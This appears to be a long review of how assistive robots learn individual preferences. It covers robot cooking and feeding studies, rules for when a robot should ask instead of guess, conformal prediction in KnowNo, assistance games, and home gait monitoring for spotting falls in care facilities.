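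Even with only three values for each setting, there are 243 possible omelettes, and nobody can eat that many. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good setting with few trials. It uses the ratings so far to predict the rating of every setting it hasn't tried, and it also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Predictions are most certain close to settings that the person has already rated. The method then gives each untried setting a score:

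score = predicted rating + κ × uncertainty

The number κ (kappa) controls how adventurous the robot is. Suppose only the salt varies, and someone has rated an omelette with two shakes 6 and one with four shakes 7. Invented but realistic predictions for more salt might look like this:

| Shakes of salt | Predicted rating | Uncertainty | Score if κ = 1 | Score if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
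| 6 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 9.3 |

With κ at 1, the robot makes the next omelette with six shakes of salt. With κ at 2, it tries seven, because it has more to learn there. It doesn't choose five in either case, although five has the best predicted rating, because that omelette would probably taste much like the last one. If the person gives the six-shake omelette a rating of 4, the predictions for all the saltier ones fall, and the robot goes back towards four shakes.

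Junge and colleagues compared this one-at-a-time method with a batch method, in which the robot makes ten omelettes with widely spread settings that don't depend on the ratings. The person can change earlier scores, which helps because it is hard to rate the first omelette before tasting the others. The program predicts the best recipe only after the scoring is finished.

The robot made 73 omelettes and adjusted the recipe for eight people, using each method for four of them. The researchers report that the batch method improved the food more reliably, but this is less convincing because their scoring favours that method. They multiplied each person's gain in ratings by how much the settings had varied. The settings varied about twice as much in the batch method (84 against 40 on their measure of variation), so the same gain in taste would count for about twice as much. They weighted the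 gains this way because an improvement means little if the recipe has barely changed.

The batch method's clearer advantage is for families. Three people rated the same ten omelettes, and the robot then made two personal versions for each person. This took 16 omelettes, while three separate batch experiments would have taken 36.

Fumiya Iida, one of the researchers, said in the University of Cambridge's *A good egg* that the omelettes generally tasted great, "much better than expected". The robot solved only a small part of the eggs problem. It could find out how much salt someone wants in an omelette, but not that they would rather have a fried egg. Someone also has to decide which settings the robot must not use, since a person on a low-salt diet might rate the saltiest omelette 10.

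### Feeding people who cannot feed themselves

Robot feeding has provided the most realistic tests of personal knowledge, with disabled people eating whole meals in their own homes. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews of 21 people who need help with eating, two of whom worked on the project throughout and co-wrote the paper. The interviews produced 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head, while another has to eat slowly for medical reasons. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during a conversation. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control.

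The resulting robot arm can feed, give drinks through a straw and wipe the diner's mouth. Each skill is a kind of flow chart with settings, such as a speed that can be low, medium or high. When the diner types or speaks a request, GPT-4o translates it into changes to the settings. The software then checks that every new value is within a range the researchers consider safe. GPT-4o can also add steps to the flow chart, but only to pause, wait for a gesture or move the arm back. Finally, the diner gets a short summary of the changes. This design is sensible because even if the language model misunderstands a request, it can't invent a new movement near someone's face.

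Diners can also create their own gestures. They record a few examples of the gesture and a few of other movements, and a language model writes a small program that tells them apart.

The two co-authors each ate three meals with the robot over several days: one alone, one in front of the television and one with company. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to put the food inside their mouth. They changed the robot's speed, silenced its voice, removed screens they didn't want to click through and had strawberries dipped deeper into the cream. With company, one wanted the arm to move back after every bite because it blocked the other person's face. The other co-author created a gesture, holding their mouth open for longer, so that the robot wouldn't mistake talking for a request for food.

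The robot picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it on 70 of 76. The researchers had to step in 18 times, or three times per meal, which would mean nine calls for help a day for someone eating three meals. Most of the causes look fixable. A network fault caused seven interventions and a damaged marker on the mug caused four, while only one concerned personalisation.

The personalisation had problems of its own, which the diners mostly sorted out themselves:

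- One diner wanted to press a button at the end of a sip, but GPT-4o applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. The diner noticed this from the summary, asked the robot some questions, and finally sent a request that named each tool.
- The robot took a nod to mean that the diner had finished drinking. The same diner dips their head when leaning forward to drink, so the robot kept leaving too early until they switched to the button.
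- This diner also wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges than on the chicken. The robot had one dipping setting for all food, so they had to keep changing it.
- At the meal with company, the diner set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, and still spent the conversation watching the countdown. They planned to set it much longer next time. A similar timer in the system goes no higher than 100 seconds, so the safety check may well have refused.

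The researchers judge that FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. It was bound to do well, because they built it to meet those requests. In a somewhat more independent test, an occupational therapist who hadn't worked on the project made up ten situations, adjusted the robot for each and preferred the adjusted version every time.

One of the two earlier systems relies more on the diner and less on the robot's knowledge. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, lists things that go wrong at meals: the diner coughs or gets drawn into a conversation, the food falls off the fork, the plate shifts. Their robot doesn't try to recognise all of these, but the diner can stop the arm, send it back or redirect it at any time. The robot needs little personal knowledge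 because the diner has to supply some with every bite, by tapping the next one on a picture of the plate. Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, office or conference room, and one of them also used it at home for ten meals over five days. Most rated it above their caregivers for independence and control.

The feeding robot in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to tell when someone is chewing, and offers the next bite when the chewing dies down. Fifteen people tried it alone and in company. They called the timing appropriate in 28 of 30 answers, compared with 26 for a robot that waited for an open mouth and 21 for one that fed at fixed intervals. In company, the fixed intervals did as well as the sensors, with 13 of 15 each, perhaps because people who are talking don't mind when the next bite comes. Two people with motor impairments who tried the sensors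 also found the timing appropriate.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a feeding robot at a shared table also has to follow the group's conversation and behaviour. FEAST's diners handled this themselves by choosing different settings when they ate with others.

### Longer use, shared homes and changing preferences

Both home feeding trials lasted five days. That was long enough to find that a nod detector didn't work, but too short to show whether people get tired of adjusting settings or whether the settings still suit them after three months. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) covers only three visits, in which care providers teach a pair of robot arms in a model home at Georgia Tech.

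The people who try these robots also tend to know them well. FEAST's two diners helped to design it, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that other people might find it more demanding. Even the two diners often forgot which gesture the robot was waiting for, and one pointed out that they couldn't check the screen while the fork was at their mouth.

Some studies deliberately exclude the robot's own mistakes. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis judged how fast a robot should move in a kitchen, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. A person controlled the robot's arm remotely to keep its performance consistent. This is a fair way to study those preferences, but people may want a robot to keep further away once they have seen it drop a bowl.

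Preferences that vary by day are especially hard to study in a laboratory. The people interviewed for FEAST said that how they want to control a robot depends on their energy, and changes over the years as an illness progresses. The omelette experiment couldn't have detected such changes. Junge and colleagues avoided spreading one person's tasting over several days, because people forget what the earlier omelettes were like. If someone rates the same omelette 8 on Monday and 5 on Thursday, their taste may have changed, or they may just be less hungry. Telling these apart would take ratings from many days. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review, notes that long use gives a robot more data about a person, but that the person keeps changing.

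Serving several users is harder in some of these tasks than in others. A cooking robot can make each person their own omelette, and a feeding robot can load a different profile for each diner. But TidyBot takes its examples from one user, so it would have the same trouble with a shared living room as the shelf-sorting programs have with a shared kitchen.

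## Theory and user studies of asking and teaching

Whenever a robot isn't sure what someone wants, it can guess or ask. A guess may be wrong, and a question takes up the person's time. In the simplest version of this decision, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Here p is the chance that the robot's best guess is right, so the left side is the average cost of guessing. Any unit works, as long as both sides use it.

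Suppose a robot is 70 percent sure which mug someone wants. The penalty is 1 for bringing the wrong mug and 0.5 for asking a question. The average penalty for guessing is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the robot should bring the most likely mug without asking.

Now suppose the person wants a drink and may have trouble swallowing. Some people with this problem need thickened drinks, because thin liquids can get into their lungs. The robot is 99 percent sure that plain water is safe, but the penalty for a mistake is 1,000. The average penalty for guessing is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is 20 times the penalty for asking a question, so the robot should ask. It would have to be at least 99.95 percent sure to skip the question, compared with 50 percent for the mug.

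Asking is more worthwhile if the robot remembers the answer. If the person would drink from the wrong mug every morning without complaining, guessing carries a penalty of 0.3 a day, and from the second morning on the total is larger than the penalty for asking once.

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose the robot puts its confidence at 99.99 percent but is right only 99 percent of the time. It will estimate the average loss from guessing at 0.1 and pour the water, when the true figure is 10. Less than one percentage point of overconfidence reverses the decision about the drink, but not the one about the mug. Language models are often overconfident, so a robot that relies on one needs a way to check p.

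### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) dealt with overconfidence by testing the model on examples first. Its method, KnowNo, turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. In one case, someone tells a robot in an office kitchen to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for anything not on the list. The model then picks a letter, and the program reads off the probability the model gave each one. Comparing letters avoids a bias in language models, which tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones.

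Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect examples of similar situations, label the right option in each, and record the model's confidence in that option. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, but 19 are enough to show the idea. If the target is 80 percent, the researchers use the fourth lowest of the 19 confidences, for example 0.31, as a threshold.

In the kitchen, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.31. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal one 0.38, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85, no other option can reach the threshold, so the robot goes ahead with it.

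A counting argument explains why this works. The 19 recorded confidences divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 gaps. If the new situation is of the same kind as the examples, the model's confidence in the right option is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. Four of them are below the threshold, so the right option stays on the list 80 percent of the time. Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident, because such a model will have given some right answers in the examples a very low confidence, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the model's lowest confidence in a right option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole job.

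In the kitchen trials, the robot chose a right plan 87 percent of the time, against a target of 85 percent, and completed the task 76 percent of the time. It asked for help in 67 percent of trials. Without help, it would have chosen a right plan only 62 percent of the time. In another test, a robot arm sorting toy food over several steps reached 76 percent against a target of 75, but asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials. These rates would annoy most people, although the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at multiple choice, the plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but the help rate rose to 86 percent.

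The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, so a robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a nursing home. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average and not for each kind of request. A robot that got all of 90 requests for mugs right but only five of ten requests for drinks would still meet a 95 percent target.

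KnowNo also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone could set a separate success target of 99.95 percent for drinks, but would need at least 1,999 examples, because even using the lowest of N recorded confidences as the cutoff only guarantees success N times out of N + 1. Labelling that many examples would take about seven and a half hours at the speed Ren and colleagues labelled their simpler ones, and finding 1,999 comparable requests for drinks would be much harder.

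### When the robot can't do what it chose

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then narrows down a list of written descriptions of these outcomes, which also includes "none of the above". If one movement is left, the robot makes it. If several options are left, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

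The researchers also traced one cause of overconfidence. In their example, someone wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that goes straight to the options picks that hole and overlooks that the person may be left-handed. Having the model first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, helped. Having it reason step by step often made it too unsure, and the robot asked nearly every time. With ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or only three more successes in 20 trials.

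A robot can meet almost any reliability target by asking constantly. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tested a small language model in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. Before training on these tasks, the model had to ask for help at every step to meet a 95 percent target. Ordinary training cut this to 12.7 percent of steps, and adding a penalty for leaving several options on its list cut it to 9.7 percent. The trained model could plan 92 percent of missions without help when the target was 85 percent, but only 50 percent when the target was 95 percent and 38 percent when it was 96 percent. If homes are anything like this grid, robots will ask most of their questions to gain the last few points of reliability.

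### Questions people can answer

A robot can avoid some questions by looking around. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) recommends asking people about their preferences and intentions, but looking first when the missing information can be found in the room. If a robot has seen only two of three mugs and asks which of the two someone wants, it may leave out the one they have in mind.

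How easy a question is to answer also matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. Their program therefore bases its questions on both how well they would separate the possible objects and how easily a person could answer them. Asking who made a mug might identify it at once, but few people would know. Almost anyone with normal colour vision can correctly name the mug's colour, though the robot may then need to ask a second question.

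People seem to like being asked some questions. In *CLARA* (2026), a system asked users what they meant by requests such as "clean this room". Users preferred it to Gemini 2.0 and found it more effective. Gemini 2.0 is an old model, so the size of the preference may differ with newer ones.

### Assistance games

A robot can also learn what people want from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same place and share one score, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. If the robot watches someone who wants coffee in the morning, it scores only when that person gets coffee. A robot that adopted the person's goal as its own would instead try to get coffee for itself.

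After each thing the human does, the robot updates its belief in every possible preference:

new belief = old belief × chance of this action given that preference, rescaled so that all the beliefs add up to 1

Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and then the person fills the kettle. They would do this 90 percent of the time if they wanted tea and 30 percent if they wanted coffee. The weight for tea is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the weight for coffee is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the chance of tea is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. With the same penalties as in the mug example, the robot can get out the tea bags without asking.

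These percentages depend on what the robot assumes about how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. For example, someone may pick up the kettle to show the robot where it is kept, not because they want tea.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to do a job alone is often not the best way to teach it. In their example, a human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of two kinds. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that paperclips are worth more and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot learns that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50.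 The human's own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. For the same reason, someone teaching a robot to make coffee should show it where the spare coffee is, even when the jar is full.

Assistance games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation and dropped the assumption that people act rationally. Even so, most games had about ten possible preferences or fewer until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) set one in the block-building computer game Minecraft. The human has a house in mind, and the assistant doesn't know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures it is. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained by a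 more common method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

Real players also needed fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, then lowered the rest after the player removed a single block. It can learn from mistakes like this with little harm because a misplaced block takes one action to remove, whereas a robot that throws away the wrong letter can't get it back as easily. *MindZero* (2026) studies the problem in simulated apartments, where a helper also has to work out how many objects the person needs and where to put them.

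The basic theory assumes that people know their preferences and that these don't change during the game, which wasn't true of several residents of the Midwestern facility.

### What a room shows about its owner

A robot may arrive when nobody is doing anything it could learn from. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that the room still contains evidence of people's preferences, because they have been arranging it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way. But Alice has been walking around the vase and it is still intact, so she probably cares about it.

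The researchers' program works through what Alice could have done before the robot arrived and searches for the preferences that make the present state of the room most likely. Suppose a careless person has a 10 percent chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room. The chance that the vase survives 20 crossings is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If Alice was equally likely to be careless or careful to begin with, an intact vase makes it 89 percent likely that she is careful.

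Shah and colleagues compared their robot with a simpler one that was told to change nothing, using small simulated grids. In one test, the simpler robot immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it where it was, while Shah and colleagues' robot walked around it. Their robot also learned tasks. When it saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty, it picked more apples without an instruction. In another room, where one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, it put the other battery in the train before the train could stop.

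The method failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. Even a careless person wouldn't have broken it there, so the robot learned nothing about Alice from the intact vase and walked straight through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered more routes, including some that passed the vase.

Shah and colleagues told the robot how everything in the room behaved and which features to look at, assumptions they call unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) had their program learn both. It could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot, but this is still far from understanding a living room.

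Real rooms also reflect what people are able to do. Slippers in the middle of the floor may mean a resident likes them there, or that bending down hurts. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its conclusions to tell the person about a conflict and ask what they want, which seems safer than acting on them.

### Asking through smart glasses

The system in *EgoAsk* watches people handle their belongings and asks them questions as they do. The user wears smart glasses with a camera, and a language model lists personal facts that could change how a robot would help with the object in view. It drops facts the system already has and scores each of the others from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and again for later usefulness. It then multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product. For someone drinking from a cup, the question might be what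 they usually drink from it. A fact unrelated to the current activity scores 0, however useful it would be later, so the system can't ask about it until the user does something related.

In the study, 18 people put away household objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. Each person did this three times, with five objects each time, and taught the robot in three different ways. They decided for themselves what to tell it, answered its questions after tidying, or answered them while tidying. The robot could ask up to three questions about each object. The scores run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean a greater burden:

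| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to what they were doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly. The clearest result is that people found it tiring to work out what a robot doesn't know. One participant didn't realise that the robot would need to know what the laptop was for until it asked. The penalty for asking in the ask-or-act rule therefore omits the extra work that a robot gives the user by never asking.

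The evidence on interruption is weaker, since the three ways didn't differ significantly overall. Some participants found the questions disruptive, and one had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Another preferred a few interruptions to worrying afterwards about what they had left out. Several wanted more control. One asked for a pause button, and another complained that the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered.

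The participants were 19 to 33 years old, and the experimenters supplied the objects and asked people to imagine owning them. The experimenters didn't check whether the robot had learned the facts correctly. The study is good evidence about how different kinds of teaching feel during an hour's session, but it can't show whether people would still answer the robot's questions after a month.

### Rules, schedules and plans

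Questions work well for facts about a cup. A caregiver who wants a robot to help several residents to bed has to describe a whole evening. Researchers are developing tools for this under the name of end-user programming, which means programming by the people who use a system. Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain*, describe the forms such a program could take:

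| Form | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | If the trash is full, empty it | It can't describe a series of steps, and it is hard to postpone |
| Schedule | Make coffee every day at 6 am and 2 pm | It can clash with something more urgent |
| Plan | Start the coffee maker, make toast, bring both, clean up afterwards | Someone has to change it if part of the work is already done |

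They illustrate the problems with invented scenes based on their time at the Midwestern facility. In one, a robot comes to empty a resident's trash while a caregiver is using the bin to sort the resident's junk mail. If the robot is following an if-then rule, the caregiver can easily cancel it, but telling the robot to come back in ten minutes may be harder. If it is following a plan, she could move the step to later, but only if the tool lets her edit a plan that a colleague wrote and the robot has already started.

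In the other scene, the robot is refilling everyone's water on schedule when a resident falls. The caregiver who goes to help needs the robot to tell another resident, who gets anxious about delays, that her shower will be late. If the robot handles tasks in the order it received them, it will finish the water first. Stegner and colleagues suggest software that ranks tasks by urgency and drops some when there isn't time for all of them, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as urgent.

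Each form also leaves open how the robot should behave in a particular room. A caregiver may know that one resident is feeling talkative today and another needs quiet, but caregivers don't have time to enter this for every task. If nobody enters it, the resident has to tell the robot. Residents who tried the robot grew frustrated when they had to keep telling it how to do something. They probably had to repeat themselves because a preference set in one program doesn't carry over to others. If a resident tells the robot to knock and wait when it brings water, it won't do the same when it brings mail unless it stores the preference under the resident's name instead of the task's. Having to repeat a preference to a machine may be especially annoying for people who already have to explain themselves to every new caregiver.

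Tools that fill in missing details could save time, but people disagree about them. Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, had 21 people program a robot by speaking to a tablet and drawing a route on a floor plan. If someone said "put the groceries in the kitchen" and drew a line from the garage to the kitchen, the program added the steps of picking up the groceries and putting them in a cabinet. Eleven people liked such additions and 13 complained, mostly about losing control (four did both). Only one of the seven people who knew no programming languages liked the additions. Seven is a small sample, but most caregivers probably don't know any programming languages either.

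Eleven people also wanted to give instructions step by step, in the order the robot would carry them out. Many relied on the written list of steps to check how the program had interpreted their instructions. Learning the tool took 26 minutes of training videos. It predates language models that can reliably turn ordinary speech into a program, so a current version should be easier to learn. Nobody in the study worked with a physical robot, and the average age was 25. Users in a care facility would probably be at least as keen to see the steps before the robot starts moving.

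Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues suggest that residents should be able to change robot tasks that involve them, but that caregivers may need to block some changes, such as cancelling a medication delivery.

### When a person's answer may be wrong

All these methods rely on people to give good answers or act in ways that reveal what they want. Some people with dementia can't always do this, and neither can someone who is delirious or half asleep. If the person's answer is right with probability a, and the robot simply follows it, the rule for asking becomes

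(a − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If the answer is always right, a is 1 and this is the original rule. If answers can be wrong, the robot needs to know whom to ask as well as when. Suppose the robot's guess is right 99 percent of the time, and the resident who wants a drink is right about their own swallowing 95 percent of the time. Following the resident's answer would lead to more mistakes. A nurse who is right 99.9 percent of the time is worth asking, because (0.999 − 0.99) × 1,000 = 9, far more than 0.5.

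Wrong answers from the person also undermine KnowNo's guarantee. In the kitchen trials, the robot asked for help 67 percent of the time and chose a right plan 87 percent of the time. If the person had picked a wrong option one time in five, the success rate would have fallen to about 75 percent, assuming the right option was on the list equally often whether or not the robot asked.

The value of a differs from question to question, even for the same person. Someone who can't remember whether they have taken their tablets may still know that they are cold. A robot that sent every question to a caregiver because of a diagnosis would miss many good answers. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to assume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence that they can't, and it treats each decision separately. A robot could start from the same assumption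 for everyday choices and make them easier, for example by holding up two drinks instead of asking an open question.

When someone else has to answer, the best person to ask depends on the question. The robot should consult a nurse or the care plan about whether a drink is safe, a caregiver about the current routine, and a relative about the past. But a daughter may remember that her father hated fish without knowing that he now asks for it, and a busy caregiver may describe whatever is quickest. The robot should record who gave each answer and when, and keep watching how the resident reacts. Pushing a plate away is some evidence that he dislikes the food, though he may just not be hungry.

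No study seems to have properly tested how a robot should choose between a resident's answer and someone else's. The participants in *EgoAsk* and the tablet study were mostly young adults, and the robot trials at the Midwestern facility excluded people with severe cognitive impairment. For some questions, no one can give a precise answer. Mrs Jones's caregivers can say that she looks more unsteady than usual, but they probably can't say how much her walking speed normally varies in centimetres per second.

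## Sensor and clinical studies of a person's normal gait

To tell whether Mrs Jones's unsteady walk is usual for her, the robot needs measurements that her caregivers don't have. Clinical researchers know how to take them. In most of their studies they try to predict falls, and in some they recorded the same people at home for months or years.

### Speed, stride length and variability

Gait is the way a person walks, and its most common measure is speed. Walking speed is stride length, the distance between one footfall and the next by the same foot, divided by the time the stride takes. Someone whose strides are 0.80 metres long and last 1.45 seconds walks at 0.55 metres a second. People can slow down by taking shorter strides, slower ones or both, and we can't tell which from speed alone.

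Variability is how much the strides differ from one another. Researchers often express it as

variability = standard deviation of the stride times / average stride time

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. If Mrs Jones's strides last 1.45 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, her variability is about 4 percent. Variability is probably closer than speed to what a caregiver means by "unsteady", since a slow walk can be even.

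Variability also takes longer to measure. *Rationale, Design, and Baseline Characteristics of the TARGET* describes a group of 2,291 older adults whom researchers are following to study falls. Each walked for at least three minutes, because that covers more than 50 strides, enough to measure variability reliably. Mrs Jones takes only 25 strides to walk a 20-metre corridor. The robot could estimate her speed from one walk to lunch, but it would have to combine several trips to estimate her variability.

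A robot that sees only one walk also can't tell an old limp from a new one. A resident who has limped since a hip operation ten years ago and a resident who started limping this morning may move at the same speed and look the same on camera, differing only in how they walked before.

Clinicians often use a fixed cut-off instead. In 2014, HCPLive reported that three researchers had proposed a diagnosis of "dismobility" for anyone who walks at 0.6 metres a second or slower, because disability and poor health increase rapidly below that speed. A person's usual speed is related to their risk of falling. In *Gait analysis with the Kinect v2*, stroke survivors at higher risk of falling walked at 0.55 metres a second on average, compared with 1.00 for those at lower risk. A resident who has walked at 0.55 for years may therefore be at high risk every day. Staff should plan for that, but calling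 a nurse about it every morning wouldn't help.

### An invented example with 60 residents

Suppose a robot flags anyone who walks slower than 0.8 metres a second. Mrs Jones always walks at about 0.55, so the robot flags her every day. Her speed varies a little from one day to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One morning she walks at 0.44, which puts her

(0.55 − 0.44) / 0.05 = 2.2 standard deviations

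below her own baseline. The table adds another resident, Mr Smith, whose speed varies by the same amount:

| | Usual speed (m/s) | Speed today (m/s) | Flagged by the 0.8 cut-off? | Standard deviations below own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Jones, ordinary morning | 0.55 | 0.54 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Mrs Jones, bad morning | 0.55 | 0.44 | Yes | 2.2 |
| Mr Smith, bad morning | 1.10 | 0.90 | No | 4.0 |

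The cut-off gives the same result for both of Mrs Jones's mornings and misses Mr Smith, who has changed the most. Comparing Mrs Jones with similar people wouldn't solve this, because people differ from each other much more than she differs from day to day. Speeds in the stroke study's higher-risk group had a standard deviation of 0.32 metres a second, so her bad morning is only a third of a standard deviation below average.

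A personal limit produces false alarms too. If a healthy resident's daily speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of them will be more than 2 standard deviations below the resident's average by chance. With one test a day on each of 60 residents, the robot would raise about

60 × 0.023 = 1.4 false alarms a day

or roughly 500 a year. If it also tested four other measures that vary independently of speed, it would wrongly flag six or seven residents a day.

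A stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. At 3 standard deviations, the robot would raise one false alarm every 12 days, but Mrs Jones's speed of 0.44 wouldn't count as unusual. The robot could also wait for two slow days in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one a month. But if an illness lowered her average speed to 0.44, she would be under the limit of 0.45 on only 58 percent of days, and the chance of her being under it on both of any two given days would be only 34 percent.

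These figures assume that the robot has an accurate baseline for each person. After two weeks of daily measurements, its estimate of someone's spread could easily be wrong by 20 percent. If it estimated Mrs Jones's spread at 0.04 when the true value was 0.05, it would set the limit at 0.47, and her chance of a false alarm on a healthy day would rise from 2.3 to 5.5 percent.

Even so, 1.4 a day is few compared with the number of alerts that some monitoring systems produce. Teton, a company that sells such systems to care facilities, reports in *Optimized Alerts* an average of 24.6 alerts per resident per day, and 11.7 with a new feature that adjusts the alert rules to each resident's risk. For 60 residents, that would be a drop from about 1,480 to 700 alerts a day. These are the company's own figures from 218 residents, and they cover all alerts, including useful ones.

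### Sensors in people's homes

Researchers at the University of Missouri have for years measured how residents walk in their own apartments. They used the Kinect, a depth camera that Microsoft sold for video games, so residents didn't have to take a test or wear a sensor.

*Using Embedded Sensors in Independent Living to Predict Gait Changes and Falls* analyses 13 residents who fell and 10 who did not, each over 3 to 48 months. The odds of a fall within three weeks were 4.22 times as high after a cumulative change in speed of 2.54 centimetres a second as after no change. A resident with a 5 percent chance of falling within three weeks after no change would have about an 18 percent chance after a change of that size. A warning would be worthwhile, but at that rate about four in five warnings would not be followed by a fall within three weeks.

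The change of 2.54 centimetres a second is also only about half of Mrs Jones's daily spread, so one morning's reading couldn't reveal it. The average of 16 mornings could, because its standard deviation is 5 / √16 = 1.25 centimetres a second, about half the change. The study calls its results preliminary. All 69 falls happened to 13 people, so a few who fell often may account for much of the effect.

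Another Missouri study supports measuring people at home. It recorded the gait of sixteen residents of an independent living facility continuously for an average of 11 months and gave them a set of standard mobility tests every month. Their average speed at home varied less from one measurement to the next than any of the test results did, and it was the best single predictor of how they would do on all the tests. Averaging speed at home smooths out the good and bad days that affect a monthly test.

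The Missouri group then tested whether the data helped residents. They randomly assigned 171 people in 13 assisted living communities to usual care or to an apartment with motion sensors, a gait sensor, and a bed sensor that recorded breathing, pulse and restlessness. Software alerted staff when the patterns changed. In earlier pilot studies, such changes had appeared 10 to 14 days before staff or residents would usually have reported a problem. After about a year, residents without sensors had declined more. Their walking speed had fallen by 0.073 metres a second, more than the 0.05 that researchers consider the smallest meaningful difference. Health care costs didn't differ between the groups.

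This is the strongest evidence that such monitoring is useful, because the sensors were assigned at random. It doesn't show how much the gait sensor contributed, since staff also received alerts from the bed and motion sensors. The benefit also depended on nurses reading the alerts and acting on them.

### How gait changes before a fall or an illness

*When Will My Patient Fall?* followed 55 older adults who later fell and 70 who didn't. Ordinary clinical tests at the start showed no major differences between the groups. In the three months before a fall, however, the fallers' walking speed at home dropped by 0.1 centimetres a second per week, or about 1.3 centimetres a second in all. A robot that compares Mrs Jones only with her last two weeks can miss such a slow decline, because each week is only slightly slower than the ones before. It would also need to keep an older baseline, perhaps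 from the month she moved in.

The fallers' speed also varied less in the last month than it had three months before the fall. This is compatible with uneven strides being a bad sign, because variation in speed over time is a separate measure. Someone who no longer hurries to the phone, for example, will have a less variable speed. An alarm that reacts only to more variation would miss this decrease.

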